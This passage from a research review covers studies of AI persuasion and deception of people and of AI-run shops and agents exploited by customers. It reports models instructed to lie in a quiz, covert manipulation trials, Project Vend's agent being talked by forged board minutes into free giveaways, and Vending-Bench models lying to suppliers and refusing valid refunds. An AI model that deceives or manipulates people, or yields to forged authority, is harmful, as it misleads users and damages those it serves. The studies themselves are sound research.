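Few participants seemed to notice the manipulation. In the financial decisions, 86.8% called the assistant with a hidden aim helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. When the assistant had the list of tactics, 28.9% did. The tactics therefore made the manipulation easier to notice but no more effective.

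### A quiz with honest and dishonest partners

A quiz measures harm more clearly because its questions have right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people in the United States, 888 to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and 354 to act as persuaders. Some questions were ordinary trivia, some paired the right answer with an invented one, and some asked for a forecast, such as whether a share price would rise.

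The researchers assigned 180 quiz takers to work alone, 354 to chat with a human persuader and 354 to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, they randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. In Claude's prompt, they allowed it to lie and instructed it to always pretend that it was steering towards the right answer. Quiz takers knew their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

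Everyone earned £5. The most accurate quiz takers and the 50 most successful human persuaders also earned £10, so both sides had some reason to try. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Quiz partner | When the partner was honest | When the partner was deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| None | 70.2 | 70.2 |

Deceptive Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, nearly twice the 7.8 points for deceptive people. Each drop counts entirely as regret, as with GPT-4o's exam answers. Without the forecasts, for which the persuaders knew only the recent trend, the drops were about 19 points for Claude and 9 for people.

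Liu and colleagues also report that people gave the answer a deceptive persuader wanted 45.7% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 35.4% when it was a person. These rates overstate the persuaders' influence, because people working alone also got about 30% of the questions wrong.

By the same calculation as for GPT-4o, listening to Claude helps people only if it is honest on more than about 55% of the questions. In the experiment it was honest on about half, so people partnered with Claude did about as well overall as people working alone.

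Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. It also used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely", and in a statistical analysis these partly accounted for its advantage. One question was whether the *Beagle* was the ship on which Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage. Claude replied that the ship was the *Endeavour* and said it remembered this from a class on the history of science. A human persuader said it was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite dog breed.

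The human persuaders were online workers with at most three minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that Claude would outdo a practised fraudster. It also may not hold for other tasks. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI was more persuasive than humans in some studies and less persuasive in others, and that much of the variation came from the context.

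A second experiment with 559 people used DeepSeek-V3 and replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories. People working alone got 75.3% right, compared with 83.6% when DeepSeek was honest and 57.8% when it was deceptive. DeepSeek misled people more often than the human persuaders in the first experiment did on the same types of question (34.7% compared with 28.2%). That comparison is weaker because the two groups took part in different experiments.

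### Ten questions of experience

Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed a human persuader. This lead shrank by about one point per question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth.

Nearly all of the decline in influence came from the deceptive questions. On these, the rate at which people gave Claude's answer fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points from first to last. The rate hardly changed when Claude was honest. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, while human persuaders kept their influence throughout.

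Quiz takers became less willing to follow Claude after it misled them, even though they weren't told any answers until the end. They probably noticed it arguing against something they already knew. They followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, after it had argued for a wrong answer while they stayed at least 80% confident of the right one. The rate barely changed after a similar experience with a human persuader.

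Knowing that the partner was an AI is a less likely explanation. About half of those with a human partner believed they had an AI partner, and they followed their partner as often as the others. Claude's style may have mattered more, since Claude repeated the same rhetorical patterns from question to question.

Experience may not help people resist misleading advice if they have no way to check it. When Sabour and colleagues studied emotional decisions, people became slightly more likely to make harmful shifts over the three scenarios. The trend was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that people were learning to resist.

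### Larger trials in 2026

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which built the model. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

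A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which was covertly promoting one side. Depending on the prompt, Gemini was instructed either not to deceive or invent misinformation, or to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table shows what share of the people who initially opposed the promoted side changed sides. The percentages were calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

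| Topic | One-sided cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% otherwise, yet it changed nearly as many minds without the instruction. Sabour and colleagues similarly found that giving an AI a list of tactics added little to the effect of giving it a hidden aim. The instruction made a clear difference only in the health conversations.

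A test that only counts manipulative phrases in a model's replies could therefore miss much of the model's influence. People even changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, though this is only a correlation.

The AI affected what participants did with real money less than it affected their opinions. In the finance task, participants received a small extra bonus, $1 in the United States, which they could keep or stake on the plan they had just made. About 52% of those who had read the cards staked some of it, compared with 60% and 62% in the two groups that had talked to Gemini. In the health task, the AI made no clear difference to how many people gave up part of their bonus for a supplement.

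The effects also varied in size by country, and people in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. Google DeepMind (2026) has since described an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation in its safety framework. The threshold is meant to flag models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour. A single threshold would have to allow for these differences between topics and countries.

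The table doesn't measure a drop in anyone's score, because neither fund was the right answer. The control group read cards instead of talking to an honest AI, so some of the difference may come from conversation being more engaging than cards.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, included a neutral chatbot. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose an e-book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The shopping assistant ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

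| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

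People chose sponsored options more than twice as often when the chatbot promoted them as when it was neutral. Hiding the promotion made it harder to spot but also less effective. The five models did not differ significantly.

The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so this is evidence that the chatbots influenced people's choices, but not that they made those choices worse. The same is true of the people whom rewards steered to a target square. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to a promoting chatbot kept it about as often as the rest. When they learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points.

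### Warnings and practice

The labels and the warning in Salvi and colleagues' experiment reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. A warning did better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI argued against each person's political views, or in a random direction if the person had no strong view. Some people first read a short text explaining that such models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side.

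Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%. But the reduction was about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and people without a warning moved 8.4 points on average, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain, so the 48% estimate is less certain than it sounds. The warning still clearly helped. Adding which side the AI would argue for made no further difference.

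The two trials may have had different results because people had different things at stake. People with a political opinion have a reason to defend it against a biased speaker, but those looking for a novel lose nothing by taking a sponsored one that sounds good, so a label gives them little reason to refuse.

It is also unknown whether warned people still listen to an honest AI. The warning didn't significantly lower their general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but neither experiment included an AI that tried to give balanced information. When Robinson and colleagues gave AI agents a similar warning, the agents became less open to good advice as well as bad. A trial with people would need both honest and misleading AIs to detect this effect.

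Practice might protect people better than a paragraph of advice. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes showing people weakened examples of AI failures, much as a vaccine exposes them to a weakened virus. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which practising against weak counterarguments also helped people resist arguments they had not practised on. That evidence predates chatbots that can change their argument when the first one fails. The fading in the quiz is more direct evidence that people can learn from an AI's mistakes, at least when they know enough to recognise them.

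### How far the trials reach

Ethics rules keep the harm in these trials small, and low stakes probably make people easier to mislead, since few would study the details of a fitness tracker they will never buy. Participants also had less opportunity to check what they were told than a real buyer, who can look up reviews or ask a friend. The quiz banned web searches, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let people leave the browser window during the experiment.

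Other limits could make the study understate the risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, who may be among the easiest to exploit. The conversations were also short, and a real manipulator could spend weeks building trust. But a longer relationship also gives the person more chances to catch a lie, so the quiz results don't show which effect would be stronger.

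Surprise can't fully explain why AI can mislead people. Sabour and colleagues presented their study as research on personalised AI help, so participants had little reason to expect deceit. But the quiz takers knew that their partner might be unhelpful, and deceptive Claude still lowered their scores by 15 points.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 are far behind current models, and even the models in the 2026 trials have successors. Newer models might argue better, or they might more often refuse to deceive people, but these trials can't show which.

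### Setting people beside AI agents

The quiz most closely matches the tests of AI agents because it measures people's accuracy when they answer alone, with an honest partner, and with a deceptive partner. The table compares its results with two earlier ones, in per cent.

| Tested party and task | Alone | Honest partner | Deceptive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the quiz, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 82 | 55 |
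| Six AI agents in practical tasks, with GPT-5 (Robinson and colleagues) | 71 | 91 | 31 |
| GPT-4o on exam questions (*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*) | 56 | 94 | 27 |

People lost about a fifth of their accuracy when their partner was deceptive, while the AI agents and GPT-4o lost about half of theirs. But people also gained much less from an honest partner, so they may have been more stubborn rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

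We can't conclude from this comparison that people are more resilient, because the tasks and the persuaders differ. GPT-5 is a stronger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a scam website is harder to judge than a question about Darwin's ship. People and language models scored much closer together in the students' trivia games, where both faced the same lies.

The results on political views, funds and sponsored books can't be compared with the agents' scores, because those studies had no right choice. People's scores in SOTOPIA can't be used for this comparison either, because nobody there tried to mislead them.

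The decisions in Sabour and colleagues' study have a best option, and they would be easy to turn into a shared test for people and language models. Participants worked from a written description of what the user needed and could afford. A language model could take the same role, talk to the same three assistants and rate the same four options. Researchers would also need to record which option each person or model preferred at the end, because a count of harmful shifts includes moves between two bad products.

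## Shops and businesses run by AI when customers try to exploit them

Customers can mislead an AI that runs a shop, whereas in the trials with people, the AI misled them. Customers can also return the next day with a new story. The best-documented case is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025.

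### The office shop

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It decided what to stock and what to charge, ordered from Andon Labs, which posed as its wholesalers, and talked to customers over Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

According to Anthropic, employees tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. They talked it into providing many discount codes, which other customers later used to get their own prices reduced. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions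 on making harmful substances.

The shop lost money, but only partly because customers exploited it. The steepest loss came from metal cubes that the agent sold for less than it had paid. Anthropic first attributed this loss to the agent quoting prices without research, but later said that mischievous employees had goaded it into the sales. The agent also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, so it would probably have done badly with honest customers too. The shop never ran with only ordinary customers, so there is no baseline for measuring how much exploitation lowered its score.

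### A manager running on the same model

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, browse the web for prices and collect payment before ordering. Its new instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set sales targets and approve financial decisions.

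After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash refused over 100 of the shop agent's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it, so counting only discounts would exaggerate how much stricter the shop became. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as the shop agent and shared many of its blind spots.

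Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the new procedures and tools, but also notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. It is therefore impossible to tell from the sales figures how much of the improvement came from a better agent and how much from weaker pressure.

Employees had also moved on to other tricks. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and the agent believed it. After a further suggestion, the agent announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to step in.

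Another employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

### Seventy journalists

When attempts to exploit the agent slowed down at Anthropic, the company offered it to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, which ran it for three weeks from mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the result in a *Journal* article, which To Vima also published.

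The newsroom started with the older version, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent enforced its rules strictly while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, but became less strict after nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, a reporter, convinced it after more than 140 messages between them that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a giveaway planned to last one day. When Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging for goods, it cut every price to zero.

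Around the same time, the agent approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, and it was soon more than $1,000 in the red. Refusing unusual purchases and unverified orders to change prices would have prevented most of the loss.

After a week, Anthropic switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while the shop agent turned down requests for price cuts and special orders. Then Long returned with a PDF meant to prove that the shop was a company whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees, along with forged board minutes that suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. The shop agent passed these on to Cash, who eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

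In the $100 persuasion game described earlier, asking for proof was a safe way to refuse because the persuader could never provide any. Long, however, provided documents that convinced the agent. An agent in a real shop needs to check a customer's claims through a channel the customer doesn't control, such as a direct message to the owner.

The newer version also faced harder opponents than the older one had at first, because the journalists had already practised for a week. In Anthropic's own office, the bias favoured the newer version. Neither trial is therefore a fair comparison of the two versions.

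Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its rules because its context window, the text a model can process at once, had filled up. Anthropic's Logan Graham added that the model had fewer guardrails than the version sold to the public. Nobody tested either explanation by running the shop again.

### One message to a service agent

Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in company offices by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Each office has different customers, and their behaviour can change from week to week, so researchers need to give each model the same exploitation attempts to count how often they work.

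*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested five models with 100 scripted messages from customers seeking benefits they were not entitled to. The messages covered ten services, including airline support, a hotel desk and a bank. Each model played the service agent and replied once to each message. Two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated from 0 to 5 how far the reply went along with the customer, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer. The table gives the success rates, statistically adjusted for the type of service and the judge.

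| Service agent | Attempts that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 gave in more than twice as often as the older GPT-4o, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to exploit. The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they treat the two judges' scores for the same reply as separate observations.

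The type of service mattered even more than the model. Attempts succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support and 28% at the hotel desk, but only 2–6% of the time in services such as a healthcare portal and a second-hand marketplace. There were only 100 messages, so these differences may partly reflect how Zhang wrote the scripts. Splitting a request into parts that looked harmless separately was the most effective of the five techniques, working about 26% of the time.

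No honest customers took part, so a service agent that refused everyone would have had a perfect score. The models also had no tools, so they could promise a refund in writing but not pay it. A company might still block a refund that a model had promised.

Testing a single reply also understates what a persistent customer could achieve, as Zhang acknowledges. If each message independently had a 6.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work is 1 − 0.935¹⁰, or 49%. At DeepSeek's rate of 26.5%, it is 95%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one airline message may resist similar ones, which would lower these figures, but a customer who sees what nearly worked can improve the next attempt.

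In the newsroom, one successful message could also set the price for everybody. With 70 people trying, the loss then depends much more on the best attempt than on the average one, so an average success rate is a poor guide to the loss.

### Remembering which clients cheat

A shop that deals with the same people for months can refuse to serve anyone who has cheated it. The agents in SocialReasoning-Bench could also refuse a manipulative counterpart, but only within a single task. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn whom to avoid over a simulated year.

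The agent runs a start-up with $200,000 and eight employees, and earns money by completing tasks for six clients. About a third of the clients are adversarial, and their tasks make up 32% of the market. They offer competitive rewards, but once the agent accepts a task, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. If the agent misses it, it earns nothing, pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised reward and loses some of its standing in the market.

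The agent's instructions include a warning that some clients are unreliable, but the program never identifies the adversarial ones. The agent can look up its successes and failures with each client. It sees only the last 20 turns of its history, so it has to record anything it needs for longer in a notebook, which it sees on every turn.

Half of the 12 models took adversarial tasks more often than the 32% expected from random choice. The three models that made the most money took them about a quarter as often as the next best model. Two-thirds of all runs had no list of clients to avoid. The table shows averages over three runs for six of the models.

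| Model | Final funds | Bankrupt runs | Dealings with adversarial clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | Listed them by about turn 25, but later accepted a task from one on the list |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | Rarely accepted their tasks |
| GPT-5.4 | Over $1 million | 0 of 3 | Rarely accepted their tasks |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | Accepted 12 tasks, all of which failed |
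| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | Returned to them without noting the pattern |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | Noted a client to avoid, but accepted a task from another that had always failed |

Even a careful agent has to lose something to find out which clients are adversarial. But one task should be enough to identify each of them, because the amount of work visibly increases after the agent accepts the task. There were about two such clients, so Gemini 3 Flash could have avoided roughly ten of its 12 failures.

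The differences in funds overstate the harm from adversarial clients, because an agent that concentrates on one or two good clients also builds trust, which can halve the work on later tasks. The top models did this. Claude Sonnet 4.6's main problem was taking on too much at once. Understaffing caused 41% of its failed tasks, and repeated dealings with adversarial clients caused 12%. Across all the models, He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to failing to detect adversarial clients.

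They didn't run the models without adversarial clients, so we don't know how much these clients lower the score here either. That would be easy to measure, since the benchmark is open and the share of adversarial clients is one of its settings.

YC-Bench varied how much history the agent could see. Three of the four models in this experiment earned the most with 30 turns and GPT-5.4 with 20, and all four did worse with longer histories. This makes the explanation of the newsroom failure more plausible, since a long history can lead to worse decisions. But the clients in YC-Bench don't talk, and they can't argue their way off a blacklist, return under another name or fake a board meeting.

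### Suppliers who overcharge

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. The agent finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait and switch, offering one deal and then substituting a worse one. Honest suppliers also bargain, and some go out of business. Unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time.

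The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. The table shows four models' balances and conduct, as reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
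| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

The agent under test sometimes exploited its business partners. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

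An agent can reach a high balance by refusing refunds to customers with genuine complaints, so a high balance doesn't prove that it can tell cheats from honest partners. Refusing those refunds fails the requirement of selective robustness. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that the highest score didn't require lying.

Too much suspicion can also be costly. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked 12th. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and customer complaints were test questions, and it suspected that its trading partners were fake. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Suspicion may have caused this, but the earlier Fable 5.1 had also done poorly, with $5,422.

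None of these balances isolates the harm done by dishonest suppliers, because every run includes them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the second version of Vending-Bench added adversarial suppliers. The original still isn't a suitable baseline, because the second version also added refund demands and delivery problems and changed the scoring.

### Losing money without hostile customers

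A baseline is particularly important for businesses because they can fail without anyone exploiting them. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents run real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. An AI-run shop in San Francisco was also losing money fast in September 2026, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes it as having no customers.

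It is also uncertain how a human shopkeeper would have fared. Anthropic wrote that its first agent fell short of what one would expect of a human manager, but no person ran the shop for comparison. For Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. Epoch AI treats this estimate as skilled human performance, although no person earned that amount.

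The newsroom trial would be fairly easy to repeat with a person, because Anthropic's agent had no sensors at the machine and knew its customers only through chat. A person could work behind the same Slack account with the same budget and tools, while the journalists tried to get free snacks without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A person would probably have dismissed the Soviet vending machine story, but might well have obeyed a convincing message about a company rule.

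## Training agents to hold their ground

Defensive prompts helped only some of the scheduling and shopping agents, and advice on handling unclear partners did little. Developers can also train a model by having it practise against a counterpart and rewarding it for good outcomes, and several recent studies report large gains from this. How useful these gains are depends on whether they last when the counterpart changes and on how the trained agent treats partners who mean no harm.

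### A buyer rewarded for low prices

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer agent built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The seller used the same model without this training. The two haggled over 802 Amazon products in training and another 128 in the test. Each agent was given only its own price limit, and the buyer could send at most six messages.

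After a deal, the buyer's reward is

(*b* − *p*)/|*b* − *s*|

where *b* is the buyer's budget, *s* is the seller's cost and *p* is the price. When a deal can benefit both sides, this is the buyer's share of the value, as in the earlier bargaining example. When the cost is above the budget, any deal scores −1, because the researchers cut off rewards below that. Walking away scores 0, and offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with −1.

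One test product was a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer had $56 to spend, and the seller had paid $23.24. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and said this was its maximum, so it earned nothing. The trained buyer offered $10, $25 and then $30, which the seller accepted, for a reward of 26/32.76, or 0.79.

The buyer learned this in stages. It first found that low opening offers worked, then went so low that many sellers refused to deal. After about 20 of the 60 training steps it became more moderate, and later it lowered its offers again while still closing about 90% of possible deals. Liu and colleagues credit the last stage to "sophisticated" persuasion. In the cologne transcript, though, the buyer mainly bluffs, calling $30 its best offer and saying it can't go higher when it has another $26 to spend.

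### Begging, insulting and unyielding sellers

To test robustness, the researchers added a few lines to the seller's prompt to create three variants. The begging seller pleads desperately at every turn, the insulting one threatens and abuses the buyer, and the unyielding one refuses almost every offer. All three still gain from a sale and want a high price, so they are not pure adversaries. The table gives average rewards, with the share of negotiations that ended in a deal in brackets.

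| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model before training | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.766 (92%) | 0.013 | 0.402 (92%) |
| Begging | 0.695 (77%) | −0.017 | 0.380 (89%) |
| Insulting | 0.499 (73%) | −0.158 | 0.126 or 0.227 (64%) |
| Unyielding | 0.117 (40%) | −0.369 | −0.001 or 0.026 (7%) |

Two of GPT-5.4's rewards have two values because the paper's main text gives lower figures than its appendix. The trained buyer is well ahead either way.

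The paper also reports a bargaining ratio, which is the buyer's share of the value in the deals it closes. A buyer can raise this ratio by accepting only very favorable deals. For example, a buyer that takes 0.9 of the value in one negotiation and fails to close the next has a ratio of 0.9 but an average reward of 0.45, while a buyer that takes half the value both times has 0.5 for both. With the hostile sellers, the trained buyer's ratios are almost the same as its rewards (0.501 and 0.499 with the insulting seller), although many negotiations failed. This is possible only if the researchers counted failed deals as zero in those ratios, so the rewards are safer to compare.

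Liu and colleagues write that general-purpose models show "artificial empathy" towards the begging seller. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-5.4 earned almost as much from that seller as from the default one. Dividing each reward by the share of deals closed also suggests that GPT-5.4 got similar terms from every seller, about 0.36 to 0.44 of the value per deal, if the appendix figures are right. It earned less from the insulting and unyielding sellers mostly because fewer of those negotiations ended in a deal.

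The trained buyer's score fell by 0.65 between the default and the unyielding seller, compared with about 0.4 for GPT-5.4. A ranking by score drop would therefore put the trained buyer last, although it earned more from every seller.

### When zero is the right score

A near-zero reward against an unyielding seller isn't necessarily a failure. The seller is prompted not to budge until it gets the maximum, and the list price is often more than the buyer can pay. If the seller won't lower its price, the best a buyer can do is leave with nothing.

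The trained buyer closed 40% of its negotiations with these sellers, so some of them did lower their prices. A buyer could therefore earn at least 0.117 on average, and GPT-5.4 earned roughly 0.1 less than that. Its shortfall, or regret, was larger with the default seller, at 0.36 or more. The most a buyer could earn from the unyielding seller is unknown, as it is for any seller played by a language model.

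Negative rewards are easier to interpret, since any buyer can get zero by walking away. The untrained model averaged −0.369 with the unyielding seller and went over its budget in 37% of negotiations. Training cut the rate of overspending to about 1%. This is probably the most dependable gain in the study, because an agent that stays within its budget is safer with any seller.

The trained buyer had not seen the hostile instructions before, but it had practised against the model that followed them. In a separate test, the researchers used GPT-5.4 as an ordinary seller. The trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408, still more than twice the 0.182 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. Both buyers lost about half their usual reward, so the tougher seller probably explains most of the fall. Some of what the buyer learned clearly works against other models. The study did not test the buyer against a new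 model with hostile instructions, or against a seller trained to beat it.

### Why ordinary training makes agents greedy

In many dealings other than price haggling, both sides can gain by cooperating, but an agent trained only to take as much as possible may destroy that gain. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with three ten-round games in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

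The simplest game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does. Over ten rounds, players can still do better by cooperating if each punishes the other for defecting.

In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each draws rock, paper or scissors in secret. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They each send one message and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Two honest players can give all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns them an average of 50 points each per round. If both always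 demand everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points.

The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by having each model play against itself and rewarding each player for its own points. All of the models learned to play greedily. In Trust-and-Split, they revealed their hands truthfully but still proposed taking all the coins.

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. It can reward a player for taking more now, but it doesn't account for how that choice changes what the other player learns. When both players learn this way, each adapts to an increasingly greedy partner until neither has a reason to share.

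### Rewarding moves for what they teach the other player

Piche and colleagues replaced this with Advantage Alignment, a method that earlier researchers had developed for small neural networks. An "advantage" measures how much better things went for a player from a given round onwards than in comparable games. In ordinary training, a move's credit is the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

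credit = own advantage now + *β* × *γ* × (other player's advantage now) × (own earlier advantages)

Here *β* sets the strength of the second term, and *γ*, a number slightly below 1, makes recent rounds count more than distant ones.

Suppose *β* is 1, *γ* is 0.9 and there has been one earlier round. The agent now considers a generous move with an advantage of −1 for itself and 2 for the other player. If the earlier round went well for the agent, with an advantage of 2, the credit is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × 2), or 2.24, so training makes the generous move more likely. If it went badly, with an advantage of −2, the credit is −4.24, so training makes it less likely.

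The agent learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment. The method assumes that the other player tends to choose whatever it expects to be rewarded for. If the agent punishes greed and rewards sharing, a partner that is still learning will learn to share. The training needs access to both players' rewards, but the finished agent does not.

The researchers trained eight copies of Qwen2.5-7B in this way. For comparison, they trained greedy agents with ordinary rewards and cooperators that were rewarded for the two players' total. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

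| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents scored 15.4 points less with greedy partners than with each other, but most of that loss was unavoidable. The best recorded score with a greedy partner was 27.5, and they fell only 1.3 points short of it, a shortfall called regret. Cooperators had a regret of 10. Greedy agents had none, but they earned far less with each other than the other two kinds did. Advantage Alignment therefore comes closest to selective robustness.

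### Opponents trained to exploit the agent

Piche and colleagues then froze the finished agents and trained a new Qwen2.5-7B opponent to earn as much as possible against them. The opponent could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate. This is a much harder test than a hostile prompt, because the opponent could search for weaknesses over many games.

The same training also worked against much larger models. After about 50 training steps, the opponent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI run with low reasoning effort. The opponent sometimes said that scissors beat rock, and got the coins it claimed as a result. It also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, after about 150 steps, but the researchers ran that experiment only once. Neither model had special training for the game, and they might have caught such a simple lie with more reasoning.

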